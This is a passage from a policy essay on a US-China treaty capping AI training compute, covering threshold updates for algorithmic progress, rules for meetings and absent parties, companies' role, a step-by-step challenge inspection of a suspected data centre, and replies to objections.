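| Three months | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.7-fold |
| One year | 3-fold | 6-fold | 9-fold |
| Three years | 27-fold | 216-fold | 729-fold |
| Five years | 243-fold | 7,776-fold | 59,049-fold |

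These figures measure effective compute, and capability grows much more slowly. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, better methods add about 0.3 points a year at fixed compute, and GPT-5 scores about one point above the original GPT-4. At that pace, if a cap were reviewed every five years, models would improve between reviews by nearly one and a half times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. With yearly reviews, they would improve by less than a third of that gap.

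The estimate is very uncertain. The yearly gain ranged from nothing to fiftyfold, depending on which family of models Ho and colleagues used to calibrate the estimate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold. The gains also depend on scale. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a decade of progress that others put at 22,000-fold may have been only about twentyfold for very small training runs.

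To cancel out sixfold annual progress, the parties would have to lower a cap of 10²⁶ operations to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.3 × 10²² after five. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 1.3 × 10²² operations in nine or ten days, and no inspectorate could watch every cluster of that size. If gains at small scale are weaker, as the evidence suggests, this problem would arrive later.

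The proposals differ on whether the threshold should rise or fall. Belfield expects it to rise so that it covers only the few largest models. Scher and colleagues want to stop models from reaching a dangerous level at all, so they would have to lower it. The treaty should therefore state the threshold's purpose. Existing law offers little help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act permits updates to its threshold but contains no formula for them.

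What happens when the parties disagree matters as much as how fast they can act. In the 2025 draft, an emergency change lapses after thirty days if either power objects, and the old limit returns. The parties could reverse this default by agreeing in advance on a schedule that lowers the cap each year unless both vote to hold it. A government that refused to compromise would then be left with the stricter limit. Legislatures could approve the schedule when they ratified the treaty, which would meet part of the American objection to New START's commission. The schedule might turn out too strict if progress slowed, and governments would probably insist on a floor for the cap.

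### Meetings and empty chairs

Given these figures, conferences every five years are far too infrequent for setting thresholds, and even the draft's three-year interval is long. But more frequent bargaining creates more chances for talks to fail, as in the simple model of treaty length. The body could therefore separate setting thresholds from reconsidering the treaty's purpose. Its technical staff could publish an efficiency estimate every quarter, the commissioners could meet twice a year to act on it, and a conference of all parties could review the treaty's purpose every few years.

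A minimum number of meetings is worth including in the treaty, but New START's minimum did not bring Russia back to the table, so rules about absence may matter more. The 2025 draft has no rule for a Council member that stays away. Since every decision needs consensus, one member's absence would block all decisions.

For technical changes, an AI treaty could borrow START's rule that an absent party's silence counts as consent. It could also keep registers and inspections running without a yearly decision, which New START required for exchanging missile test data.

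Governments could use chips to put pressure on each other in a way they never could with missiles. Scher and colleagues mention, but do not adopt, a system in which new chips need regular approval from several governments to keep working. If a country left the treaty, the others could withhold approval. This is close to the decentralised enforcement that Downs and colleagues expect to work best. However, it would also let a rival shut down part of a country's economy, and neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to accept that soon. Stopping chip deliveries to an absent party would be a milder response, though it would hurt China more than the United States.

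### The place of companies

Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. A standing body could exclude these companies, consult them or give them a formal role. Industry experts helped the ozone treaty. But Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied against the verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets.

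AI companies would have to supply most of the information. Belfield suggests that a first chip registry could work with reports from only Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That list leaves out China's own chipmakers. Countries have to impose the duty to report through national law, as the United States did in 1998, when Congress passed legislation to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American firms.

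The 2025 draft lets companies keep their chips in monitored buildings, but they would resist Article IV more strongly. It requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors before any run above 10²² operations, so a Chinese official could stop an American company's otherwise legal project. Companies would more easily accept a system in which each government licensed its own companies and the other government checked the records. Companies could send experts to the technical group, but they should not vote on thresholds that limit what they may build. The draft also protects employees who report violations and cancels any contract that would silence them, which is useful when the evidence is inside a private firm.

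### A suspected training run, step by step

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to cap training at 10²⁶ operations and to register large clusters. An American satellite photographs a new building in China that isn't on the register. It covers about 2,000 square metres but has a row of cooling towers that would normally serve a much larger building. Koopmanschap and Barten associate such a site with about 10 megawatts of power and 10,000 H100s.

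At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 of these chips would need about 117 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Each day of delay therefore uses up a little under one percent of the cap. Suppose the building has been running for 30 days when the analysts notice it.

The American commissioner sends a compliance question that day, with the coordinates, the date of the image and the feature that attracted attention. For years, Washington gave Russia less detail than this about the 9M729 missile, yet the question reveals little about the satellite that took the image. China acknowledges the question within 36 hours and replies on the fifth day that the building is a weather forecasting centre.

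The technical staff compare the answer with chip sales, electricity records and the register. Large continuous power use proves little by itself, since smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power this way. After several days of closed meetings, the Americans are still not satisfied and ask for an inspection.

A serious weakness of the 2025 draft is that a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so China could veto an inspection of its own site. The comprehensive test ban puts such decisions to a vote in a large council, but a vote can't settle a disagreement between only two members. The parties could instead give each side a small number of inspections a year that the other can't refuse. The draft's ceiling of 20 inspections a year in any country could become that quota, though in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on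 a much smaller quota for verifying a nuclear test ban.

Suppose China admits the inspectors on the twelfth day, within 24 hours of the request. Observers have watched the exits in the meantime. The building has run for 42 days, so even if every chip had been training one model, that model could have reached only about 36 percent of the cap. The inspectors count the chips and check the logs against the power used.

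If inspectors find a forecasting computer, the question is settled, much as the dispute over the III-X silos was. If they find AI chips running an existing model for customers, China has broken the registration rule but not the cap, and can correct the error by declaring the site. If they find a training run on course to exceed the cap, China must halt it. If China refused to admit them, the facts would remain unsettled, but the treaty could define the refusal itself as a violation, an option Baker and colleagues mention.

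The procedure depends on the size of the site. With 100,000 chips, the same run would take about twelve days and could finish before inspectors arrived, although a site that large is hard to hide. After a year of sixfold progress, about 1,700 chips could do the equivalent run in 117 days. They would probably need only ordinary air-cooled chillers, and the building might never stand out in satellite images.

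### Objections and replies

Satellite images cannot show what software does. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts AI with the INF Treaty, under which inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI system will do harm. This is a good argument against a treaty that limits capabilities directly, but a weaker one against a limit on training compute, because large-scale training needs buildings, power and specialised chips.

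Overhead images would still be only a first filter. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all the smaller ones. They put more trust in tracking new chips from the few factories that make them. Inspectors could also restrict what registered chips can do. Scher and Thiergart favour narrow data links between groups of, say, 128 chips, which would let each group run existing models but prevent the groups from efficiently training a large model together. These measures would not reveal how a government uses a model it already has, so promises about use would remain much harder to check.

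Diplomacy may also be too slow. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, while AI may change during a single negotiation. Delegating the threshold to a technical body, or fixing a schedule in advance, shortens the delay but copes less well with sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed to reach a given performance about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress at the older rate. Scher and colleagues propose banning some AI research to prevent further jumps. Such a ban would be far more intrusive than a compute cap, and a few researchers with ordinary computers could evade it. An emergency power to lower the cap would be more modest, but the body could use it only after learning of the new method.

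Critics of private sessions can point to the Krasnoyarsk radar, where the Soviet Union gave way only after years of public accusations. Secrecy would be harder to defend for AI, because the public would bear the risk while companies and officials held the facts. The body could keep individual questions private and publish, twice a year, how many were open and how many had been answered late. Legislators could see the full record in closed session, unlike the members of Congress who oversaw the SALT commission. A government could still go public if a question stayed unanswered, which would give the other side a reason to reply on time.

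The remaining objection is that a standing body can become a substitute for restraint. Governments could cite its meetings as progress while their companies trained AI models without restriction. Critics made a similar safety-valve argument against the 1963 test ban. The staged plan in Scher and colleagues is open to this objection because it begins with declarations and data sharing and sets limits only in its third stage, so governments could stop at the second. Scher and colleagues reply that arms control has usually developed in steps, and that nobody yet has the political will for the full treaty.

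A partial safeguard is to give the body a numerical limit to administer from the first day, even a loose one. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, and the compute behind such runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁷, which two of the eight proposals contain, would barely affect companies when governments signed it but would start to bind about a year and a half later. Governments that had signed for appearances would then have to restrict their companies, raise the cap openly or leave.
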